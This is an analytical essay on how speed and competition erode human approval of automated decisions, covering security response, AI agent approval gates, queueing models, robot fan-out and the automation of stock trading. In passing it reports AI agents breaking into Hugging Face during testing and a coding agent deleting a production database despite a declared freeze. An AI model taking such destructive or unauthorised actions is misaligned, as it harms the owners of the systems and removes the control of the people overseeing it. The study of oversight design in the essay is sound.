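# Speed, Latency and the Removal of Human Approval from Automated Decisions

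## Human approval, autonomous execution and the argument from speed

Organisations that automate a task often require a person to approve the software's decision before it is carried out. A bank may require approval for decisions on loan applications, a security team for disconnecting a suspect computer, and a company that uses AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps) for any payment or deletion an agent proposes. This gives a person the chance to stop a mistake, but it also causes delay, and some actions are worth much less, or nothing, if they are delayed. This is the basis for the argument that delay and competition together push people out of consequential decisions.

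*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 28 November 2025 in which an intruder stole working credentials for an organisation's Amazon cloud account from publicly readable storage. The intruder listed what the account could reach and tried to take on several administrator roles, but failed. The intruder then overwrote a small program that already ran with administrator rights, so that it would produce new keys to an administrator's account. The program ran successfully eight minutes after the theft.

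Suppose that an alert about the overwritten program reaches an analyst at three in the morning. She has to wake up, log in and find out whether a colleague made the change, since developers alter such programs all the time. Then she has to decide whether to cut off the account, which would also stop any legitimate work that depends on it. Ten minutes would be quick for all this, but by then the intruder has the keys. Software that cut off the account at once might have stopped the intruder in time, but on another night it would lock out a developer who was repairing a fault. An alert at three in the morning is realistic, since the security company Sophos (2026) reports that attackers deploy 88% of ransomware payloads outside business hours.

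How often an analyst would be too slow to stop an intruder is harder to say. CrowdStrike (2026), another security vendor, puts the average "breakout time" of criminal intrusions in 2025 (the time from first access to a move onto a second machine) at 29 minutes. The fastest it observed was 27 seconds. An analyst who gets the alert promptly and needs ten minutes therefore has time for containment (cutting off a machine, account or connection to stop an intrusion from spreading) against an intruder of average speed, but not against the fastest. Vendors of automated defence have an incentive to publicise the 27-second case, which is a poor guide to ordinary intrusions. Software that judges alerts by itself is much quicker than an analyst, but it also makes mistakes. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the systems of a very large company and passed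 the alerts to language models, which typically took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. The models removed 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks, so no analyst would have heard of those attacks.

### The terms

An *approval gate* is a step at which an action waits until a person allows it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a typical one, in which software assembles the facts of a security incident and recommends a response, which an administrator approves or rejects. In *autonomous execution*, a system acts without a person approving that particular action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example of each. A loan agent pulls the credit record and fills in the application but pauses for approval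 before every write to the bank's systems. A card-fraud model accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds, under rules the bank set beforehand, and a person learns of the decision afterwards.

The words "that particular action" matter in this definition because people wrote the fraud rules and can rewrite them. A bank that drops the approval gate gives up control over individual payments, but not necessarily over payments in general.

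A manager who approves each refund before it goes out is *in the loop*. One who watches refunds go out and can stop them is *on the loop*, and one who reads a list of them the next morning is *out of the loop*. Being on the loop requires enough time to intervene. A card payment that takes milliseconds completes before anyone can step in, so a person with a stop button is out of the loop for that payment, even if their official role is to supervise it.

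*Latency* is the time between an event that calls for action and the action itself. If a computer starts sending out customer records at 3:00 and somebody disconnects it at 3:12, the latency is twelve minutes. Waiting for approval may take up only part of that time, because somebody has to notice the event first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, the company's detection system picked up the attack but did not get the operators' attention, and the intruder had administrator rights within 13 hours. Alerting a person sooner or letting software act on the warning could have shortened the delay. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the first change among its repairs, and a severe signal now pages a responder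 within minutes on any day of the week.

Three further arrangements let an organisation act before anyone has approved the particular action, without leaving everything to the machine.

- A *pre-authorised limit* is a bound that people set in advance and a machine enforces, within which actions need no approval. Example: a support agent may refund up to $50 by itself.
- A *holding action* is a quick, reversible step that stops harm from growing while a person decides what to do. Example: software takes a suspect laptop off the network and leaves it otherwise untouched until an analyst has looked at it.
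- An *undo window* is the period in which somebody can still cancel or reverse an action after its execution. Example: a deleted file stays recoverable for thirty days.

Having time to undo an AI agent's action can matter more than an instruction forbidding it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live production database even though the user had declared a freeze on changes. The data was recovered because the platform had kept a snapshot.

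### A fast answer, a fast decision and a fast irreversible action

People who argue from speed often conflate three things: how quickly a system produces an answer, how quickly a person or a rule commits to a course of action, and whether that action can be reversed. A system can produce an answer quickly without anyone acting on it, so evidence that machines are good at this is not yet evidence about commitment or reversibility.

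Language models already answer fast enough for a good deal of security work. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), the slowest model took less than two minutes to analyse a five-minute window of activity, in a scenario whose core attack lasted 60 seconds. According to the same paper, human decisions and approval workflows typically take up most of the total response time, so a model twice as fast would barely change when the response happens. Hugging Face's analysis agents also worked quickly, getting through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would normally have taken days. This was valuable, but the agents were reconstructing an incident after the fact, so their speed could not have brought the first intervention forward.

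Fast execution does not prove that the decision was fast either. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is too short for anyone to weigh an offer, but the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection, so the two have settled the matter beforehand. Defenders can also decide in advance, for example by setting a pre-authorised limit.

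Ghanem lists time-criticality and reversibility as separate criteria for how much autonomy a system should have, alongside consequence, verifiability and exposure to an adversary. The separation is useful because many urgent actions are reversible. A security team can slow down a burst of login attempts or quarantine a machine, then lift the restriction an hour later. Wiping the machine is much harder to undo. For urgent steps, Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a pre-authorised limit covering only actions the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. Anything outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the system must not do it at all. This sometimes means missing the chance to act. Reversing an action also does not always undo its effects. Reconnecting a shop's payment server, for example, does not recover an hour of lost sales.

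### Low-stakes settings

Whether it is safe to act first and check later depends on how much harm a run of mistakes can do before someone corrects it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed a version of this idea for a different purpose in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He wanted to isolate a simpler part of the problem of making AI systems do what people want, so he assumed that no small number of decisions matters much. Under this assumption, only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, people can retrain it and change its behaviour before anything irreversibly bad happens.

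Christiano makes this exact with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most value that one decision can lose compared with an alternative, assuming every later decision is good. An irreversible blunder therefore makes ρ large even if the loss appears years later. The second, k, is the lag, counted in decisions, between the data people can use to train the system and the next decision it has to make. Christiano calls k "latency", but it measures delay in correction, not the delay before an action. The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before retraining catches up. The aim is for the system's total value over T decisions to fall short of a well-behaved system's by at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks the longer the system runs. Bounds of this kind have been proved for simple, convex learning problems;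 for neural networks, Christiano offers a heuristic argument. In either case, the bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

The same idea applies to automated decisions in general. A *low-stakes setting* is one in which people can correct errors before the damage becomes serious. For example, a system that issues refunds might lose at most $20 on each. If it handles 10 an hour and people need two hours to find and fix a fault, the fault costs at most $400. At 10,000 refunds an hour, with the same staff and the same two hours, it can cost $400,000. Whether the setting is low-stakes depends on how fast damage accumulates relative to how fast people can correct it, so faster execution can raise the stakes even when each decision seems too minor to review on its own.

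Delay is worse for intrusions than for refunds because the damage compounds. Each account an intruder takes over can give access to others, and in the case Brucato and Clark describe, the intruder used 19 separate identities. Twice the delay may therefore cause much more than twice the harm. A holding action slows the damage, and an undo window lets people repair more of it when they arrive.

Christiano himself did not think low stakes meant safety. He imagined a world full of safeguards in which every big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. People can correct an error only if they recognise it, so even in that world, he pointed out, things could go badly wrong if people did not understand the pieces.

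### The argument in five premises

*BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous cyber defence, applies the argument from speed to its own field. Scripts already carry out many security responses, but analysts still judge which alerts are real and what to do about them. The paper argues that this division of labour made sense while attackers moved at human speed, and that defenders must now automate the decision as well because attackers have become faster. Ghanem argues from incentives that organisations will remove approval steps because they are bottlenecks next to a system that patches a flaw in seconds. In its general form, the argument from speed has five premises, the fifth of which is also its conclusion.

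1. Some actions lose their value within the time that approval takes.
2. Whoever skips approval for those actions gains by it.
3. Those who keep approval lose business to the ones who skip it, or follow their example.
4. No other arrangement that preserves human control is as fast.
5. So consequential actions come to be executed without a person.

The first premise has to be measured for each kind of work, because it depends on how quickly a decision loses value while it waits (the delay cost) and how long a person actually takes to approve it. Some deadlines come from the event itself, as with the stolen administrator keys. Others exist only because a competitor is faster. For example, a lender could leave a loan application until Monday if no other lender was going to approve the applicant on Friday night.

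That difference matters for the second and third premises, which are easy to confuse. A company that contains intrusions automatically may gain a great deal without its competitors losing anything, because the opponent is the intruder. Besides a private benefit, the third premise requires customers, investors or counterparties to move towards the faster firm, and the slower firm to have no protection. The European Union's AI Act, as Ghanem notes, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and to intervene or halt them. A rule that required every competitor to keep the same human approval step would remove the reward for dropping it, though perhaps not for competitors abroad.

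Most of the practical disagreement is about the fourth premise. An action inside a pre-authorised limit runs at machine speed, so it is a counterexample for anyone who counts the limit as human control. It will not satisfy someone who wanted approval to catch the unusual transaction that fits every rule and is still a mistake, because no person looks at that transaction until it is over. A holding action answers this objection only where a suitable reversible step exists.

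The word "consequential" appears in the fifth premise but not in the first. The actions that expire within seconds might be mostly small ones, like a declined card payment, while the large ones can wait for a meeting. The argument works only if many actions are both urgent and serious, or if small actions add up as the refunds did.

Even where people have clearly stopped making a decision, speed may not be the reason. Ghanem identifies a second cause, which is that people who oversee a system that is usually right stop checking it. This approval fatigue can make an approval step ineffective even when it remains in place and there is no deadline. Hsu and colleagues treat it as a failure of the arrangement itself. In their view, a bank's claim that an agent runs at a given level of autonomy fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

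## What waiting costs and when an approval is worth it

The argument from speed starts with actions that lose value while someone decides whether to approve them. How much value they lose depends on why time matters, and four cases cover most of these actions.

### Four shapes of delay cost

In a race, whoever acts first takes the whole prize. If a rival reacts in 40 milliseconds, acting in 39 wins everything, while acting in 41 earns nothing, just as acting after an hour would. A single prize can be tiny. *Quantifying the High Frequency Trading Arms Race* estimates that the average race in stock trading is worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change.

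A trader decides to sell at $170.00, but the price has changed by the time the order arrives. Because small rises and falls partly cancel out, the typical price change grows with the square root of the wait, so waiting four times as long only doubles it. The price is as likely to have moved in the trader's favour as against, but waiting still costs money because the trader is acting on old information.

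Damage that spreads grows in proportion to the damage already done. If the number of machines an intruder controls doubles every five minutes, one compromised machine becomes four after ten minutes, 64 after half an hour and 4,096 after an hour, as long as there are machines left to compromise. Whether a person can help at all depends on the doubling time. The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm in 2003 at first doubled in under ten seconds.

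In the last case, the person waiting may give up. Suppose callers hang up at a steady rate, after four minutes on average. Then 22% will have hung up after one minute, 63% after four and 92% after ten. Most callers are lost early, and delay beyond ten minutes loses few more because hardly anyone is still on the line.

The shapes differ most in what an organisation gains by making its approvals twice as fast.

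| Shape | How the cost grows | What halving the delay achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Nothing until a rival acts, then the whole prize | Nothing, unless it puts the action ahead of the rival |
| Moving price | Roughly with the square root of time | A loss about 29% smaller |
| Spreading damage | Exponentially, until targets run out | In the example, 64 machines lost in place of 4,096 |
| Waiting person | Quickly at first, then levelling off | In the example, 71% of callers lost after five minutes in place of 92% after ten |

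A security team that cuts its approval time from an hour to half an hour may save most of its network, while a trading desk that makes the same cut avoids less than a third of its loss. People cannot realistically approve decisions fast enough to compete with machines or to contain damage that doubles within seconds.

### The price of half a second in the stock market

The mathematics of waiting is best developed for the case of a moving price. *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading* (Moallemi and Sağlam, 2013) models a trader who has to sell one share within a few seconds. The trader can sell immediately at the bid, the best price any buyer is currently offering, or post a limit order, which names a higher price and waits for a buyer to accept it. Buyers in a hurry arrive at random times and will pay up to a fixed amount δ above the bid, where δ is the spread, the usual gap between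 what buyers offer and what sellers ask. The bid itself moves randomly, with volatility σ.

With no delay, the best policy is to keep the limit order exactly δ above the bid and move it whenever the bid moves, so that the next hurried buyer pays the full premium. With a delay of Δt, the order that reaches the market reflects an old bid. If the bid has fallen in the meantime, the order is too expensive and the buyer passes it by. An order priced at the full premium would miss its buyer in this way half the time, so the trader asks for a little less as a safety margin. The cost of latency is the share of the trader's expected premium that this gives up. For short delays it is approximately

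latency cost ≈ (σ√Δt / δ) × √ln(δ² / (2πσ²Δt))

The first factor is the ratio of the typical price movement during the delay to the spread. Delay therefore costs more in volatile stocks and in heavily traded ones, where spreads are narrow. The second factor grows slowly as the delay shrinks, so the cost falls a little more slowly than the square root of the delay. Moallemi and Sağlam applied the model to Goldman Sachs shares for one day in January 2010, when the spread averaged 5.8 cents. A delay of 500 milliseconds, which they take as the reaction time of a very fast human trader, cost about 20% of the premium. Cutting the delay a hundredfold, to 5 milliseconds, reduced the cost to about 5%.

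For a stock with a spread of one cent, cutting latency from 500 milliseconds to less than one millisecond saves between $0.0015 and $0.0025 a share. Somebody selling 100 shares would have gained at most 25 cents on a trade for which a retail broker charged about $10. But high-frequency trading firms reported net profits of only $0.0010 to $0.0020 a share, so the saving was about as large as their entire profit per share.

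Moallemi and Sağlam estimate that, for the median stock on the New York Stock Exchange, the cost of the same half-second of human reaction time rose between 1995 and 2005 from about 5% to about 14% of the premium traders could earn. One important reason was that the exchange cut its minimum price step from an eighth of a dollar to one cent, which narrowed spreads.

None of this measures the cost of an approval, because nobody reviews a trade in 500 milliseconds. The formula also cannot be extended to much longer waits. With the Goldman Sachs figures, the cost it gives stops rising at a delay of about 1.25 seconds, and beyond about 3.4 seconds it no longer gives a real number. The model does put a ceiling on the cost of longer waits. The trader can always sell at the bid, so even a very slow one expects to lose no more than the premium, here 5.8 cents on a share worth about $170. An ordinary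 investor with no special information could afford that for an approval that prevented serious mistakes. The ceiling does not apply to a firm that keeps offers standing in the market, because faster traders can take those offers after the price has moved. The model also leaves out races between traders, and it measures what one trader gains by getting faster while everyone else's speed stays the same.

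### A break-even rule

Approval is worth its delay if it prevents enough loss. A simple model compares averages. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from a wrong action that goes through, after whatever can be undone. Let D be the delay cost per action and R the cost of the reviewer's time. Approval then pays when

p × c × L > D + R

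If 1% of actions are wrong, each wrong action costs $50,000, and the reviewer catches 60% of them, approval saves an average of 1% × 60% × $50,000 = $300 per action. If the reviewer's time costs $10 per action, approval is worth it as long as the delay costs less than $290. If a wrong action costs $500, as with a mistaken refund, approval saves only $3 per action, which is less than the cost of the reviewer's time.

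Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If they refuse a share f of the correct ones and each refusal loses G, the right-hand side gains another term, (1 − p) × f × G. With f at 2% and G at $2,000, this is about $40 per action, four times the cost of the reviewer's time in the example. This loss is easy to overlook because, unlike a prevented mistake, a good action that never happened usually leaves no record.

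An undo window lowers L, the average loss from a wrong action. Suppose somebody notices 80% of wrong actions in time to reverse them, and each reversal costs $1,000. L falls from $50,000 to 20% × $50,000 + 80% × $1,000 = $10,800, and the value of approval falls from $300 to about $65 per action. Even $65 may be too high, because the errors a reviewer catches are probably the obvious ones, which somebody would have noticed afterwards anyway. If all of them would have been reversed, approval saves only $1,000 per error caught, or $6 per action. Approval is worth most when it catches mistakes that would otherwise be noticed too late to reverse.

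The hardest number to find is c. Medicine offers some evidence, because doctors routinely correct machine-written notes. According to *For the record*, a review of research on automated note-taking, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which would put c at about 88%. Editing a draft took clinicians 4.5 minutes on average in simulations. Omissions may be harder to catch than false statements, since the reader has to notice that something is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to estimate an average. Both catch rates are probably higher than most approvers would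 achieve, because a doctor who edits a note has usually seen the patient, while a manager who approves a payment often knows only what the software shows.

The simple rule is to review either every action of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a variant in which unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions, so the harm per action grows with the share of actions that skip review. It then makes sense to review only some actions. In the paper's example, if the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions, whereas the simple rule would be to review none. If the harm is 80% of the cost, the best policy is to review nearly all of them. These figures are illustrative and not based on data, and the model assumes that every reviewed action is harmless.

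Developers often use thresholds instead. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent asks a person when its estimated chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds a set budget. These thresholds are much easier to apply than the break-even rule because nobody has to estimate a loss, but they don't account for delay or for how good the reviewer is. A trivial email has to wait for approval because it can't be unsent, and a small reversible error can be repeated thousands of times without review.

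### Reviewers become a queue

So far each action has had a reviewer waiting for it. In practice requests line up, and the delay depends on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose one person can do 30 reviews an hour, or two minutes each on average. In the standard model of a single-server queue, known as M/M/1, requests arrive at random, the time each review takes also varies at random (both follow exponential distributions), and the mean time from request to decision is

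1 / (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour)

At 20 requests an hour this is 6 minutes. At 28 it is 30 minutes, and at 29 it is an hour. At 30 the line grows without limit. The review itself takes two minutes in every case, and the rest is waiting.

Each additional request delays all the others. At 28 requests an hour, each request takes half an hour, so together they spend 14 hours in the system for every hour of work. At 29 requests an hour, they spend 29 hours. Adding one harmless action an hour to the list of those needing approval therefore adds 15 hours of waiting, much of it for actions that matter more, though a manager may expect it to take only two minutes of somebody's time.

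Adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue cuts the mean time at 28 requests an hour from 30 minutes to about 2.6. Each reviewer is then idle more than half the time. Long approval delays can therefore result from staffing decisions as much as from human limitations, and an organisation that wants fast approvals has to pay people to be available when there is nothing to approve.

AI that drafts work for people to check can lengthen the wait even when it reduces the average time people spend on each case. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the average wait depends on how much review times vary as well as on how busy the reviewers are, because a few very long cases delay all the cases behind them. Suppose a team receives five cases an hour and handles each by hand in ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. By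 this formula, the average wait before anyone starts on a case is about 31 minutes. Suppose AI then drafts the answers, so that a check takes three minutes, but 5% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that later takes 100 minutes to repair. Average human time per case falls by 20%, from ten minutes to eight, but the average wait rises to about 67 minutes, which a company measuring only time per case would miss.

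Their model also implies that c depends on the length of the line. Each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the others, so when the line is long it is rational to approve more low- and medium-risk drafts without checking them and to spend less time on the rest. Checking is therefore weakest when the most work is coming through. This is a theoretical result about a reviewer who minimises total cost, and it does not assume laziness or misplaced trust. In the break-even rule, overload weakens the case for approval by both raising D and lowering c.

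Waiting for an answer does less harm if the machine has other work to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that rely on the same person for answers and sometimes lack a piece of information, such as which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. An agent can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. The model penalizes delay, interruption and the time spent answering separately. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the question can wait in the queue while it works. The paper also shows that no ranking computed for each agent separately can always pick the right question to answer first, because the right choice depends on everything else in the queue.

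Wang and colleagues tested a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it cut total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask a person. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, and its agents request information rather than approval. The finding about timing also applies to approvals if an agent can predict that it will need one and request it in advance.

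### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers approach the same limit from the machine's side. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood define fan-out as the number of robots one person can control at once, and propose that

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot does useful work after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to the robot. A moving car needs almost constant steering, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many.

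Olsen and Wood tested the equation by having groups of eight people compete for prize money. Each person had 18 simulated robots to guide through mazes to find ten targets. Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With the planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, since much of it is thinking, so they calculated it from the other two quantities. The result was about the same for every type of robot, as it should be if the equation holds, because the controls were identical.

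Faster robots needed attention sooner. When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. With the simplest robots at their highest speed, fan-out was 0.9, so participants could not keep even one running all the time. The equation fitted less well at this extreme. It also treats interaction time as fixed, although a person with more robots spends longer deciding which one needs help and remembering what it was doing.

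If an agent works for 20 minutes between approvals and each approval takes a person two minutes, the fan-out is ten. If a new version does the same work in five minutes, fan-out drops to 2.5. The person gives 30 approvals an hour in both cases, so the faster agent doesn't increase total output unless it also needs fewer approvals for the same work. Running at full fan-out also leaves the person no slack, which makes waiting times longer, as in the queue discussed earlier. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of teams of operators sharing many robots suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

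### Amdahl's law

Even with no queue, a human step that takes the same time as ever becomes a larger part of the whole as everything around it speeds up. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the size of the effect. If a share s of the original time cannot be shortened and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

times as fast. Take a process of 100 minutes in which software could do 90 minutes of the work and a person spends ten minutes on approval.

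| Speed of the automated part | Total time | Overall speed-up | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 minutes | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 19 minutes | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 minutes | 9.2 | 92% |
| Instant | 10 minutes | 10 | 100% |

At the start, removing the approval would save a tenth of the time, and hardly anyone would think it worth the risk. Once the software is 100 times as fast, removing the approval would cut the total from 10.9 minutes to less than one. The reviewer and the chance of an error have not changed, but the approval now looks like the only cause of delay. The same reasoning applies to AI research if people still choose and judge the experiments that machines run.

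Amdahl's law gives the time saved, which may have little value. If the result goes into a report that somebody will read on Monday, a ten-minute wait on Friday makes no difference, whatever share of the process it takes up. Shortening the approval is an alternative to removing it. In the third row of the table, better summaries that halve the reviewer's time would make the whole process almost twice as fast and leave the decision with a person. But the law describes one case at a time, and software that finishes sooner usually takes on more cases. If 20 requests an hour become 200 and the reviewer can handle only 30, requests will queue and approvals will take longer than ten minutes.

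### What the averages leave out

All of these models use averages, and an average error rate doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered. A system that takes 1,000 actions a day and is wrong 1% of the time might make ten scattered mistakes a day, or it might run perfectly for 99 days and get all 1,000 actions wrong on the hundredth. The break-even rule gives $300 in both cases. In the second case, however, the first refusal can expose the fault and lead somebody to stop the other 999 actions, which makes the gate worth far more than the rule suggests. Reviewing a small sample might be enough to expose the fault. The reviewer's misses can also cluster. If the faulty actions all look equally plausible, a person who accepts the first will probably accept the rest, and an average c of 60% then gives no protection that day.

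A second weakness is that past records may not contain any of the rare, very large losses. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes a loss of $500 million, and a reviewer would stop 60% of these. Preventing them is worth an average of $3,000 per action, ten times the value of preventing the ordinary mistakes. Yet a company that checked its last 20,000 actions would have an 82% chance of finding no such loss, in which case it would estimate the benefit of review at $300 per action. The average also assumes that the company survives to make the next 100,000 decisions, which a loss of that size may prevent.

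The company that decides whether to keep the gate counts only its own losses. If customers or other firms bear 80% of the $50,000, the company's L is $10,000 and approval is worth $60 to it, although it is still worth $300 to everyone together. If the delay costs $100, the company would drop a gate that society would want to keep. A company's delay cost can also differ from society's. *Quantifying the High Frequency Trading Arms Race* estimates that latency arbitrage, which is profit from trading at out-of-date prices before others update them, acts like a tax of half a cent on every $100 traded. A firm that waited would lose its share of that profit and rightly count it as a cost of delay, but other investors would keep the money.

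## How stock exchanges stopped needing a person to execute trades

In the 1970s, almost every share trade in the United States needed a person to complete it. By the end of 2007, few small trades did. An investor still chose to buy 100 shares of IBM, for example, but no go-between at the exchange had to carry out the order. The change took about twenty years, and competition was one of its causes.

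### The specialist and the dealer

At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had one specialist, a trader who stood at a fixed post on the floor. The specialist kept the list of waiting orders, announced the best prices, ran an auction among the brokers at the post, and traded with his own money when nobody else would. Small orders waited for the specialist or a clerk to match them. This worked like an approval gate, but the specialist was looking for a price and did not judge whether the investor's decision was sensible.

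Large orders went to a floor broker. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) describes a broker who had to buy 30,000 shares of IBM. The broker would stand at the post and buy a few at a time over the day to avoid pushing up the price.

NASDAQ, which opened in 1971, had no trading floor. Competing dealers displayed their prices on a shared screen, and a broker who wanted to trade telephoned one of them. The dealer could ignore the call, or check the market before agreeing to the trade.

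At first, much of the delay came before an order reached anyone who could execute it. Vahey and Oppenheimer's *The Need For Speed* cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) report that an ordinary investor's order in 1975 took between minutes and an hour to reach the floor. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) then began sending small orders to the specialist's post electronically. The lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and Modern Market Microstructure* put the exchange's latency at two minutes before 1980 and 20 seconds in 1980. Yet a small order still took about ten seconds in 2005, although computers and networks had become far faster. The exchange had sped up everything except the person at the post, who therefore limited the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts.

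### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23%. Many brokers trying to sell shares could not reach NASDAQ dealers by telephone. Some lines were busy, but investors also accused dealers of ignoring their phones to avoid buying shares that were rapidly losing value.

NASDAQ's Small Order Execution System automatically filled small orders at dealers' displayed prices. Participation was optional, and many dealers opted out during the 1987 crash. In 1988 NASDAQ's governing body made it compulsory for dealers in its main stocks. Customers could then trade up to 1,000 shares at a dealer's displayed price without the dealer approving each trade. Dealers still set the price at which they authorised trades in advance, but they could no longer withdraw from the system when those trades became expensive.

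A rule removed the person from the process here, rather than competition from faster dealers. During the crash, dealers who were slow to answer the phone saved money at their customers' expense. Approval protects the person who gives it, and in this case the dealers' interests were opposed to those of the customers waiting to trade. The compulsory system also exposed slow dealers to an early form of latency arbitrage.

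The options trader Thomas Peterffy automated order entry for profit. By his own account, his firm connected a computer to its NASDAQ terminal in 1987 so that software could read prices and send orders without anyone typing. A NASDAQ official objected that orders had to come through the keyboard. Peterffy's engineers then built a machine that read the screen with a camera and pressed the keys with mechanical fingers, so the keyboard requirement did not ensure that a person was involved.

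### Electronic venues and one-cent prices

Island, which opened in 1996, was one of several electronic venues that matched customers' orders directly. If one customer offered to buy at $20 and another offered to sell at that price, the computer completed the trade. Customers avoided the telephone call and the dealer's spread.

This part of the history best fits the argument from speed, but the new venues needed help from regulators. A market is little use if nobody can see its prices, and in 1997 the SEC began requiring NASDAQ's public price display to include prices from the larger electronic venues. In 1998 it adopted rules for alternative trading systems, and The Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011) dates the rapid growth of high-frequency trading from then. NASDAQ eventually bought INET, Island's successor, and, as Hendershott and colleagues note, adopted it as its own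 trading mechanism.

American exchanges finished switching to one-cent price steps in 2001, on the SEC's orders. The change narrowed spreads but made work harder for people on the trading floor. When prices moved in eighths, there were three possible prices from $20.00 to $20.25, compared with 26 in cents. Orders that had piled up at one price spread out over many, so fewer shares were on offer at the best price. The best price therefore changed more often, and somebody had to type in each change.

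### The automated quotes of 2003

In late 2002, clerks at the NYSE typed all day and barely kept up with matching orders, reporting trades and updating prices. Price updates were already partly automated. If a new order improved the best price and the specialist had not published the change within 30 seconds, the system published it without him.

The NYSE wanted to win back large trades that it had lost to off-floor dealers and algorithms, so it planned to have specialists publish an additional price for large quantities. Because clerks were overworked, it freed up the specialists' time by letting software publish the ordinary best price immediately. The plan failed and the exchange abandoned it in 2005, but the automated quotes stayed. Competition for large trades had led the exchange to automate small ones.

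The NYSE introduced automated quotes gradually, which made it possible to measure their effects. Six heavily traded stocks switched to them on 29 January 2003, more than 200 followed over the next two months, and the rest switched on 27 May. Hendershott and colleagues followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003 and compared those that had switched with those still waiting, so that a general rise in the market would not distort the result. In their working paper, which the *Journal of Finance* published in revised form in 2011, they could not identify which orders came from machines, so they used the dollar value traded per electronic message as a proxy. This value falls as algorithms place and cancel more orders.

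Message traffic in the most active fifth of stocks rose by about 50% as they switched. In the largest stocks, each $100 fall in the value traded per message narrowed the quoted spread by about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the share price. Most of the benefit came from a fall in adverse selection, the loss a trader suffers when someone takes their standing offer just before the price moves against them. A typical increase in algorithmic trading during the study cut this loss by about 1.2 basis points, from an average of about 2. A likely explanation is that algorithms withdrew out-of-date offers sooner than people could.

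Investors got only part of the benefit. Those who posted offers earned more per trade after subtracting their losses, and specialists took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest stocks, so the gain seems to have gone to the specialists' electronic competitors. The study found no reliable effect in smaller stocks, but most of them switched on the same day, which left little to compare them with.

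Automation also made it harder to return to manual execution. An average large stock generated about 35 messages a minute in early 2001 and about 250 a minute, or more than four a second, by the end of 2005. Much of the increase came from software that sent more orders in response to the faster quotes that automation had made possible. Clerks brought back at that point would have had to handle this extra traffic.

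### The rule that stopped protecting manual quotes

Until 2005, regulation helped the NYSE's trading floor. Under an agreement between exchanges that the SEC approved in 1978, a market was supposed to avoid a "trade-through", which means executing an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. The agreement treated a price that a computer would honour immediately the same as one that a person had to confirm. *Regulation NMS* (2005), the SEC's release adopting and explaining its new rules, gives the response times as roughly one second for the computer and 15 seconds for the person.

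Suppose the NYSE displayed an offer at $20.00 and an electronic market displayed one at $20.01. The agreement required a broker with an order to buy to try the NYSE first and wait for an answer, even if the customer would rather have traded immediately on the electronic market. If the NYSE shares had already been sold, the offer at $20.01 might be gone too by the time the broker found out. By the square-root rule, the price would typically move about four times as far in 15 seconds as in one second, so saving one cent was often not worth the wait.

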